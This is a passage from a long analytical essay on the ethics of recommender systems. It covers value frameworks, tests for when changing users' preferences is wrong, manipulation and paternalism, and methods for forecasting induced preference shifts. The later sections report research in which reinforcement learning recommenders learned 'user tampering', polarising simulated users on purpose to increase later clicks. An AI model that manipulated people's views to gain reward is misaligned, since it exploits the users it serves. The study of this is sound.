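A method for adding up interests also includes a judgement about how much each person's interests count. Milano and colleagues give the example of Spotify, which paid artists from a common pool in proportion to their streams. Suppose Ana and Ben each pay €10 a month. Ana plays a folk singer 10 times and Ben plays a pop star 90 times. Ignoring Spotify's share, the folk singer gets €2 and the star gets €18, so most of Ana's money goes to the star, whom she never played. If each listener's fee went only to the artists that listener played, each artist would get €10.

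The follow-up paper leaves out the rights row of the grid. Milano and colleagues say they did this for practical reasons, because designers find consequences easier to build into software, and that they were not endorsing the view that only consequences matter. But the omission changes what a system may do. For example, a music service could improve its recommendations by guessing users' sexual orientation. A million users might each gain 0.001 units of utility, while fifty users each lose 10 units because their families see the recommendations and infer their orientation. Counting only consequences, the service should go ahead, because the net gain would be 1,000 − 500 = 500 units.

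A designer could raise the loss to 30 units per person, which brings the total to −500. If the service then grew to two million users while the number exposed stayed at fifty, the total would be positive again. Whatever finite weight the designer chooses, enough small gains will outweigh it. A right works differently. It removes some options before anyone adds up the gains:

$$
\max_{x \in P} \sum_i u_i(x)
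$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the utility that person $i$ gets from design $x$, and $P$ is the set of designs that violate nobody's rights. If exposing users in this way violates their rights, the design is not in $P$, no matter how many people would enjoy better playlists.

Treating rights as absolute limits also has a drawback. Any stored record might leak, so a right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid personalised recommendation altogether. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for what purpose.

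Stray and colleagues make a related point about social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Better voting methods don't settle what the options are, who may vote, or which rights a majority can't override. Somebody must decide these things before anyone can vote.

### Values as well as harms

The 21 contributors to Stray and colleagues' synthesis came from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They started with four existing lists of values and risks and added ideas from sources such as the feminist ethic of care and African philosophies that stress the bonds between people. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, then rated and discussed the values.

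The result is a table of 31 values, most with a possible measure and a possible design. For control, the measure is whether people agree with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed." For tradition and history, it is the percentage of locally produced content. For progress, the table has no example design.

Stray and colleagues write about values because a list of harms isn't enough to decide what a system should recommend. A news recommender that never shows a false story still has to choose among thousands of true ones. Their table of values includes goods that a list of harms would miss, such as inspiration, belonging and personal growth.

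The table is a limited guide to culture. The contributors note that tradition, civic engagement and environmental sustainability did not emerge as particularly relevant to online platforms in their survey or the literature they reviewed. This may be because the survey respondents were people in organisations with an interest in recommenders. A folk musician or a speaker of a minority language might have answered differently.

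Technical checklists are much shorter. *HELM* (2026), a method for evaluating recommenders built on language models, takes five dimensions from earlier research: explainability, fairness, privacy, robustness and controllability. It also checks whether the model makes things up. The five dimensions do not include cultural diversity or preference change.

### General instruments on AI and algorithms

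Karpati and colleagues cite a count of the principles in 84 sets of AI guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but freedom and autonomy appeared in only 34 and solidarity in 6. The count had no separate category for cultural diversity.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which all 193 member states adopted, gives culture a larger place. It has a policy chapter on culture, alongside others on data, gender, the environment and ethical impact assessment. In the preamble, UNESCO also recognises that AI influences "human thinking, interaction and decision-making", which is close to the subject of preference change. Implementation is voluntary, according to the OECD's 2026 entry on the *Recommendation*.

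The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020) starts from the European Convention on Human Rights. *Algorithms and automation* (2020) lists the rights the organisation considers most at stake, including privacy, equal treatment, and freedom of thought and expression. The Council of Europe asked its member states, then 47, to take a precautionary approach when using and regulating algorithms. ECNL, a civil-society organisation, wanted states to have a firmer duty to consult human rights groups when writing such rules and assessing their effects.

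Both instruments list things that should not be given up for any gain in user satisfaction, which the welfare-economics approach does not do. But they are written mainly for governments and give an engineer little help in choosing between two rankings.

| Framework | Covers | Leaves out or treats thinly |
|---|---|---|
| Milano and colleagues, review | Six concerns; utility and rights; harm and risk | Benefits to aim for; how to weigh one concern against another |
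| Paraschakis | Profiling, data publishing, algorithms, interface, experiments | Sellers and society; protection for people who never open the settings |
| Milano and colleagues, multi-stakeholder paper | Users, providers, platform and society | Rights |
| Stray and colleagues | 31 values, with measures and designs | An order of priority |
| *HELM* | Five technical dimensions, plus invented content | Culture; preference change |
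| UNESCO | Human rights, culture, gender, environment, impact assessment | Instructions for ranking; legal force |
| Council of Europe | Human rights; duties of states | Instructions for ranking; legal force |

None of these frameworks includes a test for distinguishing acceptable changes in preference from unacceptable ones. The closest is Stray and colleagues' rule that a platform should not manipulate users for the benefit of others, but the rule does not define manipulation.

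### Where the principles conflict

Privacy can conflict with fairness. To find out whether a job recommender serves ethnic minorities as well as it serves everyone else, a company needs to know or guess users' ethnicity, which many would rather keep private. Privacy also conflicts with usefulness, because a platform that never infers illness can't warn someone about early symptoms.

Users' control over their recommendations can conflict with their well-being. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if a user asks for dieting videos, but the platform can tell that she probably has an eating disorder and research suggests that the videos would make her worse. Showing them may harm her, but withholding them overrides her choice on the basis of a guess about her health.

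One user's preferences can also conflict with everyone's interests. Someone may want the cheapest product, even though it uses plastic and they would like society to use less plastic. Giving each shopper the most accurate recommendation then leads to a result that few of them want.

Some of these conflicts are less severe than they look, because a company can sometimes improve recommendations for a badly served group without making them worse for anyone else. Researchers still disagree about how often that is possible. When a conflict remains, Stray and colleagues find no widely accepted process for resolving it. They mention juries of users, and measures that companies and affected groups design together, but consider neither well developed.

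## When is it wrong to change someone's preferences?

A platform can't avoid influencing what people like. Every ranking puts some songs in front of a listener and leaves others out, and people often come to like what they hear repeatedly. An ethical framework therefore needs a test for which influence is acceptable. The main candidates are based on whether the person approves of the change, how the change came about, or whether the person ends up better off.

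Ruth, a hypothetical listener, likes one song by a singer she knows little about. One Friday she plays it on a video site, and autoplay follows it with interviews and concert clips. By Sunday night she has watched forty. Six months later she plays the singer's music every day, posts on a fan forum and has travelled to two concerts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. Whether the site has wronged Ruth depends on facts that aren't in her viewing history.

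### Why clicks don't settle the question

Like welfare economics, a recommender trained on engagement infers what people want from what they choose. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, criticized this inference in two papers from the 1970s, and Brown applies Sen's argument to feeds. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feels ashamed of buying another packet. Sen concluded that we also need evidence such as introspection and discussion.

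*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. If Ruth opens gossip rather than news nine times in ten, she may prefer gossip and usually act on that preference, or she may prefer news and give in to temptation that often. Both explanations fit her record equally well, and even with more clicks, choosing between them would require an assumption about how rational she is.

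Researchers can at least ask people what they want and compare the answers with what the ranking picks. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

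The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking also selected more partisan tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one. Yet people said they wanted its political selections less than the chronological feed's. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selections, which counts against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want.

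Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have included few polite tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that what people ask for is good for them or for politics.

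In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X users' values with those expressed in their "Following" and "For You" feeds. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 users completed a survey covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, because people often engage with what they disagree with. Such posts aren't always unwelcome, though, since a pacifist may have good reason to read arguments for war.

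### Endorsement

Someone who says "show me more of this" is reporting an ordinary desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people also have second-order preferences, which are desires about their desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that want. An addict who acts on the craving anyway is, in Frankfurt's phrase, a "passive bystander" to the forces behind the action.

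One possible test for recommenders is that a change in someone's preferences is acceptable if the person, on reflection, endorses the resulting preference. The best argument for this test is that it lets people judge their own preferences. A new taste for opera and a new taste for gossip can both pass, and no one else has to decide which is better.

Building partly on Frankfurt's idea, Brown holds that one part of being authentic is acting on desires you endorse. Brown's example is a woman who became a lawyer to please her parents but really wants to paint. Brown argues that recommenders get in the way of this kind of authenticity because they learn from signals such as watch time, which hardly count as decisions.

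Brown cites experimental support from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. With no incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. The finding concerns how long people use their phones, not what they come to like. It still qualifies Sen's point, because behaviour can reveal a second-order preference if the designer gives people a way to act on one.

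Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that someone can feel uncomfortable about a guilty pleasure and still be content to keep it. People can also want a taste they lack. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. A recommender that tried to freeze everyone's preferences would fail this person. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject any remedy that penalises preference change regardless of whether the user welcomes it.

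### How a recommender can help people understand themselves

For Brown, the other part of authenticity is self-understanding, which recommenders can help people gain. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify offered a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. Brown also imagines Hao, a man in his forties who has long known he is bisexual but has given it little thought during his marriage to a woman. A feed full of LGBTQ+ content prompts him to ask how much that part of him matters.

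The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks there is something wrong with learning about your own mind from an algorithm's inferences. Doyle's example is an Amazon wristband that infers its wearer's mood from their voice. It would be odd to rely on the band's reading when you tell someone you are angry. The band generalises from other people, and a group average is the wrong basis for judging whether you are angry or what you want.

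Brown replies that Hao and House took the software's suggestions as a reason to ask a question, then answered it themselves instead of deferring to the software, much as a friend's remark might make someone rethink a career. That seems right, but only if the person knows roughly why the suggestion appeared. If Hao's feed reflects only his neighbourhood, as Farah's may have done, he can learn nothing from it about how he behaves.

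House's experience is also a problem for the endorsement test. A feed that served only what House already endorsed would never have offered the playlist. For the test to count discoveries like this as acceptable, it has to include approval that comes after the change.

### When the new self approves

If someone's later approval counts in favor of changing their preferences, the change itself can produce that approval. Six months ago, Ruth would have found her present life a bit silly, but she now says the singer is the best thing that has happened to her in years.

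Suppose Ruth rated two possible years out of 10, one spent on varied music and one as a devoted fan.

| | Varied year | Fan year | Gain from becoming a fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Ruth after | 4 | 9 | +5 |

The earlier and later Ruth each prefer their own life. Adding the two gains gives +1, which appears to favour the change. But if the site changed her preferences more, so that the later Ruth gave the fan year 10 and the varied year 1, the total would rise to +5. A recommender would therefore do better on this test by changing people more thoroughly.

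The philosopher Alfred Mele gives an extreme version of the problem. Ann is a hard-working academic who has chosen that life for herself. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean has Beth brainwashed in her sleep, and she wakes with Ann's values and wholeheartedly endorses them. If endorsement is all that matters, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, note that philosophers who rely on endorsement usually accept such conclusions, though most people find them very hard to believe.

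Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a process milder than brainwashing that fits Ruth's case well. A system assigns someone to a category, such as fans of a genre, and keeps recommending items from it. The category then takes up more of the person's attention and begins to figure in how they describe themselves. By the time anyone asks Ruth whether she approves, she answers as someone the feed has partly shaped.

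Asking the earlier Ruth is also a problem, because she didn't know what loving this music would be like. If an earlier "no" were always final, nobody could acquire a taste they didn't already want. Requiring both Ruths to approve is safer but very restrictive. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule of this type from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Kanwal and Tran object that following the rule would often mean doing nothing.

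A more promising repair also takes into account how the preference was formed. Mele and the philosopher John Christman both combine endorsement with a capacity for critical reflection. For Ruth, this means telling her truthfully how the site kept her watching and seeing whether she still approves, while she can still change her mind. This would expose many cases in which approval depends on ignorance. It wouldn't help with Beth, who might learn all about the brainwashing and be grateful to the dean for it. To explain what is wrong in her case, we have to look at what the dean did.

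### Hidden influence and manipulation

Under a process test, whether it is wrong to change someone's preference depends on how the change happened, whatever the person thinks of it afterwards. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes three ways of influencing a decision. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's power to decide. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer the decision towards the manipulator's ends. It doesn't require lies, since a true message can be timed to reach someone at a weak moment.

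One case is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could tell when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could target users at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. If an advertiser did use such knowledge, the teenager would see an ordinary advertisement and not know why it appeared at that moment.

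The best argument for a process test is that it can explain how someone is wronged even when they are happy with the result or the attempt to influence them fails. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. An experienced user who ignores clickbait keeps control of their choices, but whoever wrote it still treated them as a target to exploit.

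Manipulation may not have to be hidden. Another of Susser and colleagues' cases is Uber, which told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 away from making $330. The figure was arbitrary, and the message played on people's fixation with goals. A driver may recognize the tactic and keep driving anyway. Ashton and Franklin agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that people can be manipulated even when they are aware of it. This matters for feeds because most users know what autoplay is for. If manipulation had to be hidden, a platform could avoid the accusation by adding a notice.

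A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply, often correctly, that users know about autoplay in general but not which of their own weaknesses the system has found. But Ruth could read a full report on her weaknesses on Saturday night and still be unable to stop.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, proposes instead that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. On this view, a manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it. This describes engagement ranking rather well, since the training objective of a model that predicts clicks has no term for whether users see good reasons to click. But the definition may be too broad. A shop that puts chocolate beside the till is careless in the same way, and few people would call every such shop manipulative in a sense that calls for a ban. Carelessness seems to be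 a matter of degree, becoming serious when the influence is strong, personal and hard to escape.

Ben Colburn, as Franklin and colleagues report, objects to unconscious influence because people who don't know what caused a preference can't correctly understand why they have it, which interferes with their autonomy. He accepts changes that come from learning or deliberate work on one's own character. But people pick up accents, favourite foods and much of their musical taste without noticing, and Bonicalzi and colleagues cite decades of psychology on how easily trivial features of a situation affect choices. A rule against all unconscious change would make most upbringings wrong. A better test is whether the preference would last if the person learned where it came from. A taste for your grandmother's cooking usually would, but a sudden wish for a face cream might not if you learned that the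 seller had waited until you felt ugly to advertise it.

People also differ in which influences they mind. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about how their own preferences change. One listener may be happy for an app to broaden her taste without telling her, while another wants to be asked. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect someone and ask for consent first, much like the age ratings and content warnings on films. They also note that a system could get around this by first changing what kinds of change the user accepts, then proceeding with permission. The proposal also assumes that a designer can forecast the effect, which would have been difficult for Ruth's forty videos.

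### Welfare and adaptive preferences

Under an outcome test, whether it was wrong to change someone's preferences depends on whether the change made their life go better, not on whether they approve of it or how it was brought about. The test's strength is that a harmful change can count as wrong even if the person sincerely defends it, as when someone comes to see their eating disorder as self-discipline. A nudge towards exercise can also be acceptable under this test even if nobody noticed it.

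The outcome of changing someone's preferences is hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran point out that the people who became less polarised after leaving Facebook in the 2018 experiment also reported greater well-being, but they followed the news less. Whether their lives improved depends on how much being informed matters.

A deeper problem with satisfaction surveys is that people can adjust their wants to what they have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that shrinks to fit the available options without the person intending it. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone deliberately learns to want what they can have.

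Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to politics in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of the women she describes, Jayamma, had carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for decades. Men there earned more and could move up to skilled work that was closed to women. Jayamma didn't complain, and seemed to regard this as the way things were. She might have reported no problem in a satisfaction survey. Kanwal and Tran point to a wider feminist and anti-racist literature, according to which unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk.

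A recommender can shrink someone's options without their noticing. For example, Uxía, a Galician speaker, might use a music service that rarely suggests songs in Galician. She stops looking for them, and two years later she tells a survey that she prefers songs in Spanish. She endorses her taste, nobody exploited a weakness, and she gives the service five stars.

Elster's work suggests testing whether a preference survives when the old options return. One that came from experience should survive, while one that came from the options' absence may reverse. The service could put Galician songs back in Uxía's recommendations for a few months and see whether her interest revives. If it does, her earlier survey answers reflected her limited options as much as her taste. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because she may really have changed her mind or may have gone too long without the songs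 for her interest to revive. Nobody should treat every preference formed with limited options as suspect, since everyone's options are limited.

Nussbaum's remedy is to judge people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, including being healthy, forming their own idea of a good life, and playing. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first can choose to eat. Under a similar framework, evaluators could check whether Uxía can easily find the other songs, without judging which songs she chooses.

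### The fan under all three tests

The three tests can give different answers about Ruth, depending on details that leave her listening record unchanged.

| What happened to Ruth | Endorsement | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed clearly labelled suggestions, made friends on the forum and is glad | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, but the site had learned that she can't stop watching when lonely and sent her clips at those moments | Pass | Fail | Pass |
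| The suggestions were labelled and she is proud to be a fan, but she sleeps four hours a night and spends her rent on tickets | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The suggestions were labelled and the hobby is harmless, but she is ashamed of it and wants to stop | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures call for different responses. In the second row, the site has wronged Ruth even though she is glad. In the last row, it is less obvious that anyone did wrong, but the site now has a reason to offer her an easy way out. In the third row, the site has a reason to intervene but may not have the right to.

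They also need different evidence. The site can check the process from its own records and can ask Ruth whether she endorses the change. To learn about her sleep and her rent, it would have to watch her more closely, which is a serious drawback for a test meant to protect her.

This gives some reason to treat the process test as a minimum requirement. The test doesn't rely on the judgment of someone whose preferences the system helped shape, and a platform can apply it without monitoring people's whole lives. But it isn't enough on its own, because the suggestions in the third row were open and well labelled and still led to disaster, and Uxía's case involved no trickery.

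### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is never sufficient reason to compel them. If Ruth keeps clicking on concert clips, and the company running the site shows her fewer because it has decided that, on reflection, she would rather read novels, it seems to have replaced her judgement with its own. A company that did this to billions of users would be deciding what sort of people they should become.

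One reply is that there is no neutral feed to return to, because engagement ranking already favours some sides of a person over others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a study in which people could rank their feeds by values they chose themselves. Existing engagement feeds expressed values with a personal focus far more strongly than values with a social focus, with average scores of 4.14 and 1.55. The order produced by participants' own settings did not correlate with the engagement order. This makes it hard to argue that engagement ranking simply respects users, although a values setting may miss plenty that people want from a feed, such as news of their friends. The reply is also limited because, even if influence is unavoidable, a platform still chooses how much to use and for what purpose.

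A better reply is to let users set the goals. Defenders of libertarian paternalism, a position associated with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, hold that it is acceptable to guide people towards their own goals without coercion. If Ruth asks the site to stop autoplay at midnight, a site that obeys her is hardly being paternalistic, even if she objects when midnight comes. The case is less clear if the site turns autoplay off at midnight for everyone and lets people turn it back on. The freedom to opt out matters less than it seems to, because few people ever change their settings. A site that secretly makes the clips duller after midnight fails the process test, even if its motive is kind.

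Even where users set the goals, someone has to decide how much weight each wish gets. Many philosophers define a person's true interests by the preferences they would have when calm and well informed. Franklin and colleagues object that some people feel most themselves in emotional moments, so a rule that always favours cool reflection imposes a preference they may not share. They add that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Ruth adores a singer but faintly wishes she had more refined taste, the site should let her enjoy the singer's concerts.

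Some limits on a feed aren't paternalistic, because they protect other people. Reducing the reach of a false rumour may frustrate someone who enjoys it, but the purpose is to prevent harm to others. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds as a whole, weighing qualities such as trustworthiness against relevance, and also thought about what others should see. Mill's principle also doesn't apply to children, whose preferences parents and schools shape deliberately. When the user is fourteen, people would more often complain that the platform did too little.

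### Governing preference change over time

Kanwal and Tran try to address several of these concerns in a single design. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. On a Saturday night Ruth may want one more clip, plan to be up early, think of herself as a serious violinist, and value loyalty to her friends. All four change over time, partly because people use the system. So Kanwal and Tran model the user's preferences and beliefs, along with the state of the world, as things the system's actions can change.

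They then let the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set the layers of a person's preferences against one another too much.
- Reflective endorsement: the person shouldn't look back on the whole course of events with too much regret.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't move preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
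- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate, for instance by letting Ruth think that the singer is penniless and needs her money.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The list combines constraints on endorsement, process and outcome, and one constraint can make up for another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement is judged by the preferences a person ends up with, so on its own it would allow the site to change Ruth until she approved. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. Other combinations work less well. Ellie House's recommendations may well have caused inner conflict, and a system that kept such conflict low might have withheld them.

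For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the gap at time $t$ between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system, $\pi$, and under a baseline, $\pi_0$:

$$
\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t
$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$ and $d$ is a measure of distance. $B$ is a total budget for influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change. Estimating $\theta_t$ for a real person is a separate technical problem.

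As written, the formula doesn't quite achieve its stated aim. $\Delta(t)$ measures the total distance from the baseline at time $t$, so $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far someone moves, regardless of speed. If the limit is 0.2 and is checked monthly, an overnight jump of 0.19 is allowed, but a drift of 0.01 a month breaks the limit in the twenty-first month. The budget has a similar flaw, because a lasting change uses up more of it every month. If Ruth stays 0.19 from the baseline and $B$ is 2, the budget runs out after eleven months, even if the site stopped influencing her after the first weekend. Limiting how much the distance can change from one month to the next would come closer to the aim.

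The choice of baseline matters more than the algebra. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, where the aim is to change what pupils care about. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, a user's existing gambling habit would count as normal, and helping the user recover would count as influence to be limited.

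## Can a designer predict and limit the preference changes a system causes?

To limit a recommender's influence in the way Kanwal and Tran propose, a designer has to forecast how people's preferences will change under a system that nobody has used yet. Researchers have done this fairly well for simulated users but have not shown that it works on real ones. Even with a perfect forecast, the designer would still have to choose a baseline for judging the change.

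### Why a long-term system gains from changing its users

A short-sighted recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with next. Some platforms have moved to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward over time, and the reward is usually engagement. A recommendation that the user ignores can then still score well because of its effect on later clicks.

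Suppose Leo, who leans left, clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post he sees annoys him and raises his chance of clicking later left-wing posts by five percentage points. Showing him a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately but adds 0.05 for each later left-wing post, so it increases total clicks if more than six of those follow. A system that maximizes only the next click would show Leo nothing but left-wing posts and get 12 clicks on average over 30 posts. Showing seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because by then he would click 75% of left-wing posts.

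In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering, where the system changes a person's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. They trained a reinforcement learning system on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. As with Leo, seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

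The system learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks. It then switched to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. For right-wing users, it followed the same sequence with left and right reversed. It skipped the middle phase for the centrist user, whom opposing posts did not polarise. The same pattern appeared with partisan users whose click rates had not appeared in training.

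The software kept only counts of what it had shown and what the user had clicked. It had no explicit model of anyone's opinions and no instruction to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore define tampering without reference to intent. They compare the strategy a system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two strategies ever lead to different recommendations in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence.

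They also tried a much cruder method, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar engagement, so tampering was hardly necessary, but repeated training kept producing it. This shows that reinforcement learning can find a manipulative strategy where one exists. However, the researchers wrote the users' responses into the simulation, so real people may not respond the same way.

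*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a simple case in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the original person, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change.

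Keeping the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait gets clicks but reduces trust in the platform over time, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons.

Another possible fix is to reward the system for the engagement that a separate model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The system would then get no reward for changing the real user. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics for her own reasons would still see very little political content, because the model would be out of date. The designer needs a way to distinguish the changes a system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

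### Forecasting preferences before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for predicting and limiting preference changes before a system goes live. It represents a person's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers, and describes each item with a list of the same length. Suppose Ruth, the casual listener who became a devoted fan, has the preferences (0.6, 0.4), where the first number is her liking for the singer and the second her liking for other music. A concert clip of the singer is (1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the clip's engagement value to Ruth, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

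The platform can't observe these numbers, so the second step is to infer them from records of what it offered people and what they chose. A neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next moment from their history. The designer supplies a formula for how preferences lead to choices, in which people usually pick what they value most. Training adjusts the network until the formula, applied to its estimates, predicts the choices people made.

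The formula is an assumption, but the method needs such an assumption because it can't separate preferences from errors using clicks alone. When Carroll and colleagues tested a formula that was somewhat wrong, the estimates remained close to the best possible ones. Larger errors in the formula made the estimates worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a designer could notice.

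The third step is to simulate Ruth under the new recommender. The network estimates her present preferences, the new recommender picks a list, and the network simulates her choice from it. The simulation adds the list and the choice to her history, then repeats the cycle. Averaging many such runs forecasts how her preferences are likely to change. Because earlier recommendations may already have changed her preferences, a variant of the method uses a second network to work backwards, estimate what they were when she joined, and replay events from there.

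### Measuring the change

The last step compares the forecast with safe shifts, the preference changes that a designer provisionally trusts. Carroll and colleagues measure the gap as

$$
D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{induced}} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]
$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person chooses at step $t$ under the new recommender, $u_t^{\text{induced}}$ is their preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The measure adds up how much more the chosen items are worth under the induced preferences than under the safe ones.

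Suppose Ruth's safe preferences are (0.6, 0.4) and the new recommender would move them to (0.9, 0.1). A concert clip, (1, 0), is worth 0.9 under the induced preferences and 0.6 under the safe ones, a difference of 0.3. If she picks ten such clips in a row, the differences add up to $D = 3.0$.

If Ruth instead picks a song by someone else, (0, 1), it is worth 0.1 under the induced preferences and 0.4 under the safe ones, a difference of −0.3. Ten such songs give $D = -3.0$, while five clips and five songs give $D = 0$. Ruth's preferences have changed by the same amount in all three cases.

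Carroll and colleagues call $D$ a distance, but it is better understood as the extra engagement value that depends on the change in Ruth's preferences. This is the part a long-term system could gain by changing her. Unlike a distance, $D$ can be negative, and it can be zero even when the two sets of preferences differ. The straight-line distance between Ruth's two sets is about 0.42, whatever she plays, so a designer who sees $D = 0$ can't conclude that her preferences stayed the same.

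This also affects how $D$ works as a penalty. During training, Carroll and colleagues subtract one $D$ for each of two safe shifts, which they weight by $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Write $V$ for the total value of the chosen items, judged by the preferences in the subscript. The objective then becomes

$$
V_{\text{induced}} - \nu_1 D_1 - \nu_2 D_2 = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,V_{\text{induced}} + \nu_1 V_{\text{safe 1}} + \nu_2 V_{\text{safe 2}}
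$$

With both weights at one third, the system maximises the average of the three values. It scores well by offering things that Ruth would value as she is and as she would have been. This reduces what the system can gain from changing her, without directly limiting how far she changes. If the weights add up to more than one, the first term turns negative and the system scores better by showing Ruth things she has come to dislike.

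### Results on simulated users

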